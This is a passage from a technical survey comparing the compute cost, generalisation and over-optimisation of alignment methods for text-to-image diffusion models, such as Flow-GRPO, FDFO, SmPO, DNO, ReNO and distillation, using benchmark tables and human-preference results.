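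Inherited models can also pass on their weaknesses, which a GPU-hour total would not show. Alibaba's team describes training on the output of proprietary models as a common shortcut for academic groups with little compute. They warn that it may create a closed loop in which errors accumulate and data become more uniform, and that it may keep new models from developing abilities the original models lack.

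One compromise is to divide the inherited compute among the projects that use it. Z-Image's pre-training took 290,000 GPU-hours, which would add 290 GPU-hours to each project if 1,000 shared it, not far below Luo's entire total, and 29,000 if ten did. This method is of little practical use because the result depends heavily on the number of projects, which nobody knows in advance.

The sunk-cost argument seems right for choosing a method to apply to a public model, provided that the total includes anything only one method requires. It can't justify the ratio of 820, which counts pre-training for Z-Image but not for PixArt-α. A comparison between an academic run and a company's model has to include pre-training for both or neither.

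### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would give each method the same starting model, reward, hardware and tuning budget, then measure the GPU-hours needed to reach the same score on a held-out metric. The comparison between FDFO and Flow-GRPO comes close to this. McAllister and colleagues trained the same model with both methods, using LoRA and the same rewards, processor type and number of images per epoch. They also searched for better Flow-GRPO settings and concluded that the official ones were close to optimal.

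FDFO's 19-fold speed-up over Flow-GRPO compares the time each method takes to reach a given level of the training reward. The same ratio can't be calculated for prompt-following on OneIG-Bench, a held-out test, because Flow-GRPO never reached the score that FDFO had after 200 epochs. A curve of the held-out score against GPU-hours would be more informative than any single ratio, because it would show both how fast each method improves and where it stops improving.

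Compute per iteration is a poor basis for comparison because methods make different numbers of updates in an iteration. *FlowAWR* reports that its method takes 1.59 GPU-hours per sampling iteration, 49 per cent less than TempFlow-GRPO's 3.14. But TempFlow-GRPO makes two updates per iteration and FlowAWR makes one, so both take about 1.6 GPU-hours per update. Which method needs less compute overall depends on how much each update improves the model.

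Equal tuning is the hardest condition to meet. Lu and colleagues used identical settings for PNAPO and the methods it was compared with for fairness, but settings that suit one method may make another perform worse. *Flow-DPPO* (2026), which compares several online methods, follows the official recommendations for how far an update may change a step's probability before clipping. The limit is 0.0001 for Flow-GRPO and 0.000004 for its variant GRPO-Guard, a 25-fold difference. A fairer comparison would give each method the same number of trial runs and use the best settings found for each.

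Trial runs can take far more compute than the run researchers report. The main results in *Flow-DPPO*, which cover three image models and several methods and rewards, took about 90,000 GPU-hours. Ablations and other supporting runs brought the total to about 140,000, nearly six times what Alibaba reports for Z-Image's post-training. Luo's 384 GPU-hours leave out the ablations, for which the Chinese company Xiaohongshu provided compute.

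## How does the cost of generating images change the comparison?

Training happens once, but a model may go on to generate millions of images. The compute it uses over its lifetime is

lifetime cost = training cost + number of images × cost per image.

A method that takes little compute to train can therefore take more in the long run. SmPO, the offline preference method, trained SDXL in 151 A800 GPU-hours, but the trained model still needs many steps for every image. DMD2 took 3,840 A100 GPU-hours to distil SDXL into a one-step generator. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, give 6.9 seconds per image for SDXL and 0.3 for a distilled version. If both times apply here, and an A800-hour equals an A100-hour, the totals in GPU-hours are:

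| Images generated | SDXL trained with SmPO | One-step SDXL from DMD2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 343 | 3,848 |
| 2 million | 3,984 | 4,007 |
| 10 million | 19,318 | 4,673 |

These totals don't account for image quality, and DMD2 doesn't train on preferences. But they show that which of two methods uses less compute can depend on how many images are generated.

### Alignment without training

Some methods have no training cost. They leave the model's weights alone and use extra compute on each image.

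Best-of-N sampling generates N images from different starting noise, scores them with a reward model and keeps the best. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) describes this as a random search over starting noise and measures its compute in network passes. Each guided step takes two passes, so at 50 steps per image, best-of-10 takes 1,000 passes, compared with 100 for a single image.

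The gain from each additional image shrinks quickly as N grows. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 images is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 is 1.87 above, and the best of 100 is only 2.51 above. Real scores behave similarly. In *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), Zhang, Lin and colleagues used HPSv2 to choose among images from SD1.5. Choosing from 10 images raised the average score by 4.0 points, and choosing from 20 raised it by 4.7.

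On an H100, best-of-10 took 6.3 seconds, only about 4.7 times as long as a single image (1.34 seconds), because the processor works more efficiently on ten images at once. A busy service could batch ordinary requests in the same way, so best-of-10 would still need close to ten times the compute there.

With a one-step generator, decoding and scoring the candidates can take longer than generating them. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues, 2026) avoids decoding every candidate by scoring the image model's internal activations instead. This reduced the combined time for generation and scoring by 63 per cent.

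Reward-guided sampling tries to steer a single image by adding the reward's gradient to each sampling step. It resembles an older technique, based on gradients from an image classifier, that *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) set out to replace. Backpropagating to the noisy image roughly doubles the compute for a step, not counting the compute for scoring. Steering is difficult because the reward applies to the finished image, which the sampler can only estimate partway through. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested one such method on SD1.5 with three reward models, and all three scores fell slightly.

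#### Optimising the noise

A frozen generator g turns a given noise z into a fixed image, so gradient ascent can improve the noise instead of the weights:

z ← z + η ∇r(g(z)),

where η is the step size. Tang and colleagues' method, direct noise optimisation (DNO), does this through all 50 sampling steps. It adjusts both the starting noise and the fresh noise added at each step, which raises the reward faster than adjusting the starting noise alone. With gradient checkpointing, each update takes about three times as much compute as generating the image.

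The optimised noise can become so unlike random noise that the model no longer handles it properly. When Tang and colleagues optimised for brightness with the prompt "black duck", the duck turned white. They added a penalty for noise whose statistics would almost never occur in a random draw.

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, reduce the compute by using one-step generators. ReNO makes 50 updates to the starting noise, using four reward models together, and keeps the best image it finds along the way. To keep the noise realistic, it adds the term

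(d − 1) log ‖z‖ − ‖z‖² / 2,

where d is the number of values in the noise. This term is largest when the noise has length √(d − 1), which is about 128 for a 512 × 512 image in Stable Diffusion.

On an A100, ReNO takes 20 seconds per image with SD-Turbo, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, and 50 seconds with a one-step SDXL at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. ReNO raised SD-Turbo's GenEval score from 0.49 to 0.62 and the one-step SDXL's from 0.56 to 0.65. Scoring the images takes much of this time. An update with SD-Turbo takes 0.2 seconds with CLIP as the only reward and 0.4 seconds with all four rewards.

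#### Optimising the path

Zhang and colleagues' method, direct trajectory optimisation (DTO), avoids backpropagating through the image model. Each sampling step is a weighted sum of the current noisy image and the network's prediction, so the finished image is a weighted sum of the starting noise and all the predictions. If we treat the predictions as free variables, the reward's gradient with respect to each one is its gradient with respect to the finished image, multiplied by a known constant.

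Changing the predictions freely would soon produce images that the model would never make. After each update, DTO runs the sampler again and moves each prediction back towards the network's own:

new prediction = network's prediction + wₜ × (optimised prediction − network's prediction).

The weight wₜ starts at 0 at the noisiest step, rises to about 0.5 midway through sampling, and is 1 for the remaining steps. Ten rounds plus the initial image take 11 runs of the sampler, or 1,100 passes with 50 guided steps per run. At 1.34 seconds per run, this would take 14.7 seconds, but the measured time was 16.7 seconds.

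Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on SD1.5, with HPSv2 as the reward. One of them, DATE, optimises the encoded prompt. VQAScore measures how well a picture matches its prompt, using a model that answers questions about images.

| Method | Seconds on an H100 | HPSv2 | VQAScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, original | 1.3 | 23.5 | 70.4 | 0.015 |
| Best of 10 | 6.3 | 27.5 | 76.9 | 0.565 |
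| Best of 20 | about 17 | 28.1 | 78.0 | 0.643 |
| DATE | 16.6 | 29.2 | 72.5 | 0.339 |
| DTO | 16.7 | 40.8 | 79.2 | 0.702 |
| DNO | 427 | 33.7 | 76.7 | 0.591 |

DTO was about 26 times as fast as DNO and scored higher. It beat best-of-20 by a large margin on HPSv2, the score it optimised, but only slightly on VQAScore and ImageReward. Best-of-N is hard to beat by much on held-out measures, perhaps because it only selects images that the original model could have made.

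### When training becomes cheaper

Suppose training takes T GPU-hours, an image takes s seconds, and the alternative is best-of-N with the original model. Ignoring the time for scoring, training uses less compute in total after

n = 3,600 T / ((N − 1) s)

images. If T is 12, s is 2 and N is 10, that is 43,200 / 18, or 2,400 images.

Those values of T and s are realistic. Tang and colleagues estimate that AlignProp takes about 12 A800 GPU-hours to train SD1.5, which then makes an image in 2 seconds. AlignProp raised the HPSv2 score from 27.8 to 33.0. The last column of the table shows the number of images beyond which AlignProp uses less compute than each untrained method.

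| Method without training | Seconds per image | HPSv2 | Break-even, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of about 300 | 600 | 29.8 | 72 |
| DNO, 50 sampling steps | about 300 | 32.4 | 145 |
| DNO, 15 sampling steps | 60 | 34.1 | 745 |

DNO is the fairer comparison because its scores are close to AlignProp's. Even the faster version of DNO loses its advantage after fewer than 1,000 images. Best-of-300 does worse on both compute and quality.

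After a longer training run, it takes many more images to break even. FDFO took about 90 H200 GPU-hours to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which makes a 512 × 512 image in 0.54 seconds with 40 unguided steps. Best-of-10 with the same reward models would take about 5.9 seconds for each image it keeps, so training would use less total GPU time after roughly 60,000 images. A popular service could make that many in a day, though a hobbyist may never do so.

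These calculations assume a single reward. A user who wants bright pictures one day and symmetrical ones the next would need a training run for each, while a search method can switch rewards immediately. However, *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) reports that search needs more tuning of its settings than training-based methods do.

### Fewer steps and no guidance

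Distillation can save more GPU time during generation than it uses in training, even if the images get no better. 1.x-Distill used 71 A100 GPU-hours to distill Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which Eyring and colleagues timed at 4.4 seconds per image. If the distilled model takes half a second per image on the same processor, the time saved equals the training time after about 65,000 images.

Z-Image's post-training took far more compute, but the distilled model needs eight passes per image instead of about 100. By a rough count of operations, the 92 passes saved on a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image would take about 11 seconds on an H800 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed. Even if distillation had used all 24,000 GPU-hours of post-training, it would have saved that much compute after about 8 million images.

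Counting passes can exaggerate the saving, because some of the work doesn't depend on the number of steps. *Four-Step Text-Bearing Image Generation via Distillation with Local Response Regularization* (2026) describes a distilled version of GLM-Image, a model that runs a language-model-like stage before denoising. Going from 50 steps to four cut the number of steps by a factor of 12.5, but made the model only 3.3 times as fast, reducing the time per image on an A100 from 5.82 seconds to 1.74. These times imply about 0.09 seconds per step and 1.39 seconds of fixed work, so cutting steps could make the model at most 4.2 times as fast.

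Comparisons between different models also mix the effect of using fewer steps with other effects, such as model size. Luo and colleagues' one-step generator takes 1.88 per cent as long as FLUX.1-dev does with 50 steps, but it has less than a quarter as many weights.

Removing classifier-free guidance saves up to half of the generation time. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that FLUX.1-dev took 50.4 seconds per image with guidance and 25.6 without it on an Nvidia A6000. Reward training may make guidance unnecessary, since both push the model towards pictures that match the prompt, and FDFO's main runs didn't use it. If the trained model without guidance were as good as the original with it, each 40-step image would save 0.53 seconds on an H200. The time saved would then equal the 90 GPU-hours of training after about 610,000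 images. That is ten times as many images as in the comparison with best-of-10, because dropping guidance saves only 40 passes per image.

### Learning to choose the noise

Searching for good starting noise from scratch for every image repeats a lot of work, which can be reduced by reusing the results. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) counts the passes for GOLDEN, a method that ranks starting noises on a set of validation prompts and then uses the best ones for new prompts. With the search spread over the benchmark images, the total was 209 passes per image. If generating the image takes 50 of those passes, the search accounts for the other 159, which would fall to about 16 per image if the search were spread across ten times as many images.

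Another option is to predict which noise will work well before generating anything. *Naïve PAINE* (2026) uses a small network to rank 100 candidates for a prompt and pick the best ten. This takes 44 milliseconds on an Nvidia RTX 6000, or under 5 milliseconds per image. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) tested a slower predictor, which has to run part of the image model on every candidate. On some models, choosing among 100 candidates took several times as long as generating the image.

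Eyring and colleagues' 2025 method, HyperNoise, trains a network to improve the noise directly. The network f is a copy of the one-step generator with LoRA weights. It takes random noise z and outputs a correction, and the frozen generator g turns the corrected noise into an image. Training minimizes

½ ‖f(z)‖² − r(g(z + f(z))).

This is the usual alignment objective, except that the penalty applies to the starting noise, which has a known Gaussian distribution, instead of to the images. If the correction f(z) changes only gradually with z, the divergence between corrected and random noise is close to the average of ½ ‖f(z)‖². Passing both kinds of noise through the same generator cannot increase the divergence, so the penalty also limits how far the images can drift from the original model's. Training does not force f to change gradually, but the correction starts at zero and the penalty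 keeps it small.

HyperNoise adds one pass per image and gains roughly half as much as ReNO on GenEval:

| Generator | Original | HyperNoise | Best of 50 | ReNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 (0.2 s) | 0.57 (0.3 s) | 0.60 (10 s) | 0.63 (20 s) |
| SANA-Sprint | 0.70 (0.2 s) | 0.75 (0.3 s) | 0.79 (15 s) | 0.81 (30 s) |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.68 (0.7 s) | 0.72 (0.9 s) | – | 0.76 (40 s) |

The extra pass seems worthwhile. SANA-Sprint scored higher with one step and corrected noise than with four ordinary steps (0.73). Fine-tuning the generator itself with LoRA on the same rewards lowered its one-step score to 0.67.

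Eyring and colleagues trained HyperNoise on six H100s but don't report the total time. A rough estimate of how its compute compares with ReNO's is still possible, because both methods repeatedly generate an image, score it and send the gradient back. HyperNoise trained on about 70,000 prompts for about 25 epochs, or about 1.75 million images, while ReNO makes 50 updates for each image it generates. If one training image takes about as much compute as one ReNO update, HyperNoise uses less total compute than ReNO after about 35,000 generated images, but it achieves only about half the improvement.

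A network of this kind can also replace guidance. *A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance* (2024) trains one to refine the starting noise so that unguided sampling produces nearly the same image as guided sampling. For a 50-step sampler, this single correction replaces the 50 extra passes that guidance needs.

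## Do the gains hold for other measures, prompts and human judges?

Most of the results so far are scores from reward models, often the same one used for training. A rising training reward shows only that a method can increase that reward. To find out whether the images improved in other ways, researchers need a held-out measure, which is a score, benchmark or human judgement not used in training.

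The generators aligned with Diff-Instruct++ learned from ImageReward alone, but they also had high aesthetic and HPSv2 scores. Luo calls this "zero-shot generalization" and infers that a model aligned with a good enough reward will readily do well on other preference scores. The table gives results on 1,000 captions of photographs, with PickScore multiplied by 100.

| Model | Reward scale | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | PickScore | CLIP |
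|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α, 25 steps | – | 0.82 | 6.01 | 22.7 | 31.20 |
| One-step student | 0 | 0.74 | 5.91 | 22.5 | 31.04 |
| One-step student | 1 | 0.85 | 6.03 | 22.4 | 30.76 |
| One-step student | 10 | 1.24 | 6.19 | 22.5 | 30.80 |
| SD1.5, 25 steps | – | 0.22 | 5.32 | 21.6 | 31.13 |
| One-step student | 0 | 0.29 | 5.26 | 21.6 | 30.64 |
| One-step student | 100 | 0.46 | 5.44 | 21.8 | 30.33 |
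| One-step student | 1,000 | 0.82 | 5.78 | 21.9 | 30.30 |

The aesthetic score supports the claim for both models. PickScore rose slightly for SD1.5 but not for PixArt-α, whose aligned student stayed just below its teacher. The CLIP score, which measures how well images follow the prompt, fell slightly for both. With SD1.5 at a reward scale of 100, raising the guidance weight from 1.5 to 4.5 brought CLIP back up to 31.00 but lowered the aesthetic score from 5.44 to 5.30. Luo suggests adding CLIP as a second reward.

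On HPSv2's own benchmark, the PixArt-α student scored 28.48 and its teacher 28.25. Luo gives no HPSv2 score for the student before alignment, so these scores don't show how much the reward training helped. The student beat its teacher by 0.33 on prompts for concept art and 0.32 on those for paintings, but by only 0.13 on those for photographs. This fits the painting-like look of the pictures at a reward scale of 10. None of the scores in the table measures realism directly, so they could stay level or rise while the pictures became less photographic.

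The aligned model still made simple mistakes. In Luo's examples, the version with a reward scale of 1 left out a pair of pear earrings, gave Iron Man extra hands, blurred a woman's eyes and mouth, and drew two birthday cakes when the prompt asked for one. Luo picked these failures from several attempts and calls the misread prompts occasional but gives no rate.

### How independent are the scores?

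An improvement on a second score means more if the two scores have little in common. ImageReward is built on BLIP, a network that relates images to text. PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and a small network computes the aesthetic score from CLIP's image features. The three preference models also learned from different sets of human choices. Shared weights or labels therefore can't explain why training on ImageReward raised HPSv2 scores.

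Shared tastes are a more likely explanation. The people who made those choices mostly compared pictures from early generators, and tended to prefer vivid colours and rich detail. A model can raise several scores at once by producing more of both. McAllister and colleagues found that HPSv2 and PickScore changed in very similar ways during training. Even CLIP, which was not trained on preferences, behaved similarly, but favoured guidance more strongly. A gain on HPSv2 after training on PickScore is therefore weak evidence of a general improvement.

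Even between preference scores, transfer can be small. In the SDXL experiments with Diff-Instruct\*, adding PickScore as an explicit reward barely changed ImageReward.

Luo and colleagues report that the finished Diff-Instruct\* model beat the much larger FLUX.1-dev on PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP, using Parti-Prompts, a standard set of varied test prompts. ImageReward and CLIP were not training rewards, so optimising PickScore does not fully explain the result. But scores learned largely from older pictures may barely reflect a larger model's strengths, such as fine detail.

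### Five rewards and five measures

Lu and colleagues used each of five scores in turn to label the stored pairs, trained SD1.5 on them with SmPO, and evaluated every version on all five scores. The table gives median scores, with the best trained result in each column in bold.

| Labels from | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SD1.5) | 20.83 | 23.61 | −0.078 | 5.390 | 34.71 |
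| PickScore | **22.08** | 29.31 | 0.885 | 5.831 | **37.19** |
| HPSv2.1 | 21.87 | **29.50** | **0.889** | 5.790 | 36.81 |
| ImageReward | 21.77 | 28.98 | 0.864 | 5.766 | 36.71 |
| Aesthetic score | 22.01 | 29.26 | 0.832 | **5.958** | 36.16 |
| CLIP | 21.78 | 28.77 | 0.843 | 5.759 | 37.08 |

Every labeller improved every measure, and the choice of labeller made little difference. HPSv2.1 rose by 5.16 points with the worst labeller for that measure and by 5.89 with the best. Training with ImageReward's labels did not produce the highest ImageReward score.

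Much of this apparently excellent generalisation probably comes from the images. All five versions trained on the same stored pictures, and only the labels differed. Plain supervised fine-tuning on that dataset had already raised HPSv2.1 to 28.60.

The choice of labeller mattered most for the CLIP score. Labelling with the aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt, gave the highest aesthetic score but the lowest CLIP score of the five labellers. This CLIP score was slightly below the 36.24 from supervised fine-tuning, so the aesthetic labels seem to have reduced how well the model followed prompts.

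### When the model makes its own images

Online training gives the reward more influence, because the model can move towards whatever scores well instead of staying close to a stored dataset. McAllister and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore, with a vision-language model that judged prompt-following, and with a weighted sum of the two. They measured prompt-following and variety with OneIG-Bench, and estimated human preference with HPSv2.

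The choice of reward made a large difference here. PickScore alone improved HPSv2 scores a good deal but prompt-following very little. The vision-language judge improved prompt-following but was less effective on HPSv2. With FDFO, the paper's own method, combining the two rewards gave the best results on both measures but barely changed OneIG-Bench's scores for text rendering and style, which neither reward measures directly.

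Variety fell fastest with PickScore and slowest with the vision-language judge. It fell in fewer epochs with FDFO than with Flow-GRPO, but only because FDFO's reward rose faster.

The wording of the question given to a vision-language judge also affected the images. Asking whether an image was of professional quality often led to non-photographic styles, while asking whether it looked photorealistic produced mostly realistic lighting. Scoring each question separately and adding the rewards worked better than asking one long question, because the judge's answer to a combined question tended to depend on whichever part was easiest to assess.

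#### With and without guidance

Most people who use an image model turn on classifier-free guidance, so McAllister and colleagues repeated the training with guidance weights of 2 and 4.5. The gap between guided and unguided models was wide at first but narrowed during training. At the end, stronger guidance still gave higher scores for prompt-following and preference, but it reduced variety further.

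Reinforcement learning had a limited visible effect on models that started with guidance, mainly adding a little detail to the background. Guidance could therefore have provided much of the improvement in the unguided runs without training, at twice the compute per image. But training does seem to do more than replace guidance. When McAllister and colleagues matched the trained model and the guided original for variety, the trained model's pictures were considerably more detailed.

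### Do the gains hold for new prompts?

In an early test in 2023, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained a model with AlignProp on prompts about some animals and tested it on others. The reward rose for the new animals too. This is an easy test, because the model can apply the same change of style to any animal.

The gains from preference training also hold on broader sets of prompts. Lu and colleagues compared SDXL trained with SmPO against the original on 3,200 prompts from the HPDv2 dataset and on the 1,632 Parti-Prompts. The SmPO version won 94.5 per cent of comparisons on HPDv2 and 92.6 per cent on Parti-Prompts when scored by HPSv2.1, but only 56.2 and 55.6 per cent when scored by CLIP. For these two scores, the choice of measure affected the win rate far more than the choice of prompts.

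Compositional skills are a harder test because a model can't learn to count by adopting a style. Flow-GRPO's training prompts and reward both came from GenEval, so Liu and colleagues also tested the method on object types and counts absent from training, and on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with quite different objects and relationships.

| Test | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
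| GenEval, overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| GenEval, 20 unseen types of object | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Counting five or six objects, after training on two to four | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| T2I-CompBench++, left, right, above, below | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| T2I-CompBench++, depth | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| T2I-CompBench++, number | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| T2I-CompBench++, colour | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| T2I-CompBench++, shape | 0.567 | 0.613 |
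| T2I-CompBench++, texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |
| T2I-CompBench++, non-spatial relations | 0.315 | 0.320 |

The model had clearly learned more than GenEval's prompts. Its accuracy on unseen objects was nearly as high as on familiar ones, and its score for two-dimensional spatial arrangement on the other benchmark almost doubled. But the gains were smaller on tasks less like the training task. On GenEval, the score for position had risen from 0.24 to 0.99 and the score for counting from 0.50 to 0.95. The model also became much better at drawing five or six objects when asked, but it still got the number wrong about half the time. Scores for texture and non-spatial relations, which GenEval does not test, hardly changed.

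Skills of this kind do not come free with preference training. In the DanceGRPO experiments, training FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 alone lowered its GenEval score.

### Over-optimisation and its remedies

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking, or over-optimisation, as a rise in reward scores while people judge the images to be worse or to contain undesirable patterns. A reward model is reasonably accurate on images like those it was trained on, but training the generator can lead it to produce images unlike any of those, for which a high score is a much less reliable sign of quality.

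*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from the University of California, Los Angeles, examines rewards for aesthetics and human preference separately from rewards for matching the prompt. Training with a range of reward models produced images that scored highly despite visible artefacts.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early, which saves compute. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* argues that early stopping ends training before the collapse but does not remove its causes. The developer also needs a held-out measure to know when to stop.

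A penalty for departing from the reference model can do better than early stopping. As described earlier, it preserved image quality in Flow-GRPO's GenEval runs without lowering the final GenEval score. Liu and colleagues also measured other scores on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts unrelated to GenEval. ImageReward rose from 0.87 to 1.03 with the penalty but fell to 0.44 without it. The aesthetic score fell in both cases, from 5.39 to 5.25 with the penalty and to 4.93 without it.

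When PickScore was the reward, removing the penalty didn't lower any of the quality scores, perhaps because they overlap with PickScore. But the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. Average scores alone would not have revealed this loss of variety. The penalty prevented it, although Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking on some prompts.

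The penalty's strength needs tuning. In SmPO, both halving the usual value and raising it by half lowered all five scores. FDFO would need a weaker penalty than Flow-GRPO to reach its best balance between variety and reward.

Another option is to change the form of the penalty. Diff-Instruct\*'s penalty on score functions kept the images closer to real photographs than Diff-Instruct++'s penalty did, but most of that advantage disappeared with longer training.

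Several remedies change the reward instead. Combining rewards gives the model fewer ways to raise the total without improving the picture. This worked well for FDFO, but *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* finds that it only partly solves the problem, because several reward models can fail to penalize the same artefacts. The study adds ArtifactReward, a small model trained on a small curated dataset to penalize artefacts, and reports significantly more realistic images in several training set-ups.

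Prabhudesai and colleagues combined rewards by fine-tuning a separate model for each one and averaging the models' weights. The averaged model did well on the corresponding combination of rewards. A developer can change the balance between rewards without further training, but must first train a model for each reward.

Pairwise rewards address a weakness of GRPO, which divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Scores of 20.00, 20.01, 20.02 and 20.05 therefore produce the same advantages as 20, 21, 22 and 25, so training can optimize for differences that no person would notice. Pref-GRPO, cited in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), uses pairwise preferences as its reward. A judge can compare the images in a group two at a time, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. An image that already wins every comparison gets no extra reward for a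 higher score.

The table shows the estimated extra compute for these remedies, based on McAllister and colleagues' timings for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The baseline for one-step alignment is ten passes through the image model.

| Remedy | Added to 40-step reinforcement learning | Added to one-step alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty using a reference model | 29%, plus longer training | Already included |
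| Penalty on score functions | – | About 30% |
| Vision-language judge as a second reward | 2% | At least 27% |
| Artefact detector, if it is as fast as PickScore | 1% | At least 14% |
| Comparing every pair in a group of 16 | At least 14% | – |

The last row assumes that each of the 120 comparisons takes at least as long as judging one image. With 10 sampling steps instead of 40, those comparisons would add at least 52 per cent. The figures for one-step alignment are minimums because the gradient also has to pass back through the reward model. Even with the vision-language judge, one-step alignment would still take far less compute per image than 40-step reinforcement learning.

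### What do people prefer?

Human evaluations are rarer than automatic ones, and usually small. Lu and colleagues asked six people to choose among pictures from four versions of SDXL, for 50 prompts:

| Version of SDXL | Share of overall choices |
|---|---|
| SmPO | 72% |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22% |
| MaPO | 3% |
| Original | 3% |

SmPO also won 63 per cent of the choices for visual appeal and 67 per cent for matching the text. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were so few prompts, but the lead is much too large to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. The six judges may not represent users in general.

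The raters preferred SmPO in 77 per cent of the choices that went to either SmPO or Diffusion-DPO. PickScore predicted the same figure on the HPDv2 prompts, while HPSv2.1 predicted 87 per cent. CLIP rated the two models almost equally, so the raters saw a much larger difference in prompt-following than CLIP measured. Either CLIP misses improvements that people notice, or the raters gave attractive pictures extra credit for matching the text.

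Automatic scores predicted people's choices fairly well in the SmPO study but badly in the larger study by Shen and colleagues, where three of the four methods had directly maximized HPSv2.1. ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DanceGRPO all raised that score, but the 13 raters marked no more of their images as excellent than of the original FLUX.1-dev's images. SRPO left the score unchanged but did far better with the raters.

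A majority preference can also hide unwanted changes. Lu and colleagues noticed that stereotypes in the Pick-a-Pic data may lead their model to produce overly feminized pictures for prompts that don't mention gender. The five scores in their evaluation probably wouldn't detect this.

### Does low cost predict poor generalisation?

In these studies, how well the gains generalise depends much more on the choice of reward, and on how far training pushes the model towards it, than on how much compute the method uses. For example, the painted look of Diff-Instruct++ images came with a high reward scale and had nothing to do with saving compute. People also preferred SmPO's images to Diffusion-DPO's, and SRPO's to DanceGRPO's, although SmPO and SRPO took far fewer GPU-hours.

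Those pairs of methods differ in several ways besides compute. The comparison between FDFO and Flow-GRPO is better controlled because both trained the same model on the same rewards. Flow-GRPO, the slower method, had more side effects. By the time it reached a given reward, its pictures had drifted in style, which McAllister and colleagues attribute to the random part of its updates. After about 500 epochs, grid-like patterns began to appear and disappear. At epoch 830, strong horizontal stripes covered almost every picture, but they were gone five epochs later. At epochs 670 and 1,000, most prompts produced simple cartoons. FDFO never produced the grid patterns, even in equally long runs.

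Training FDFO past its best point, at about 200 epochs, used more compute and made the model worse. The images became less varied and their colours steadily more saturated. Eventually even PickScore began to fall, although it was part of the training reward.

A more efficient method also reaches this point sooner. Flow-GRPO's official code takes 380 GPU-hours to reach its best point. With the same compute, FDFO would run to about epoch 840, far past its own best point. A developer who switches to a faster method therefore also has to shorten the run.

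Saving compute by leaving out a safeguard, such as Flow-GRPO's reference penalty, can still harm generalisation. Relying on a single public reward model carries a similar risk. A direct test would be to stop several methods at the same reward and have a large group of people compare the resulting pictures. McAllister and colleagues compared pictures at matched rewards, but relied on automatic measures and their own inspection.

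## Do cheap methods work on larger models and for safety?

Researchers usually develop alignment methods on small models, because each trial run takes less compute. For example, Luo introduced Diff-Instruct++ on PixArt-α, which has 0.6 billion weights, while FLUX.1-dev has 12 billion and HunyuanImage 3.0 has 80 billion. On a larger model, training might become unstable, or the method might work but have less to improve.

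### Distillation on larger models

The standard form of distribution-matching distillation becomes unstable on larger models. *SenseFlow* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that DMD2 works on SD1.5 and SDXL but doesn't converge reliably on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has 8 billion weights, or on FLUX.1-dev. The problem lies in the assistant, the network that has to keep up with the student's changing images. When it falls behind, the difference between its predictions and the teacher's pushes the student in the wrong direction. Updating the assistant more often didn't solve this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, where training still oscillated with 20 assistant updates for each student update. By the earlier count of 4K + 6, going from 5 updates to 20 would also raise the compute from 26 passes per image to 86.

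Ge and colleagues found a solution that takes very little compute. After each student update, they move the assistant's weights φ slightly towards the student's weights θ:

φ ← λφ + (1 − λ)θ, with λ just below 1.

Averaging the weights makes sense because both networks started as copies of the teacher. A second change helps the student make the large jumps between its four noise levels. The teacher does the first part of a jump and the student does the rest, then the student learns to reach the same point in a single jump. The two changes add about 7 per cent to the training time. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the student's ImageReward score was 0.38 with neither change, 1.02 with the first and 1.17 with both, compared with 1.16 for the teacher.

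The student's advantage over its teacher was smaller for the larger models. Without an explicit reward, the SDXL student beat its teacher by 0.12 on ImageReward, compared with 0.04 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 0.03 for FLUX.1-dev. On GenEval, the SDXL student scored 0.03 above its teacher, the Stable Diffusion 3.5 student matched its teacher, and the FLUX.1-dev student scored 0.03 below its teacher.

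Adding an explicit reward leads to different results. *Distribution Matching Distillation Meets Reinforcement Learning* reports DMDR results on three models, each distilled to four steps. HPSv2.1 was one of the training rewards, while PickScore and GenEval were held out.

| Teacher | Weights, billions | HPSv2.1, teacher | HPSv2.1, student | PickScore, teacher | PickScore, student | GenEval, teacher | GenEval, student |
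|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 2.6 | 27.15 | 32.98 | 22.11 | 22.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2 | 28.40 | 32.11 | 22.18 | 22.49 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
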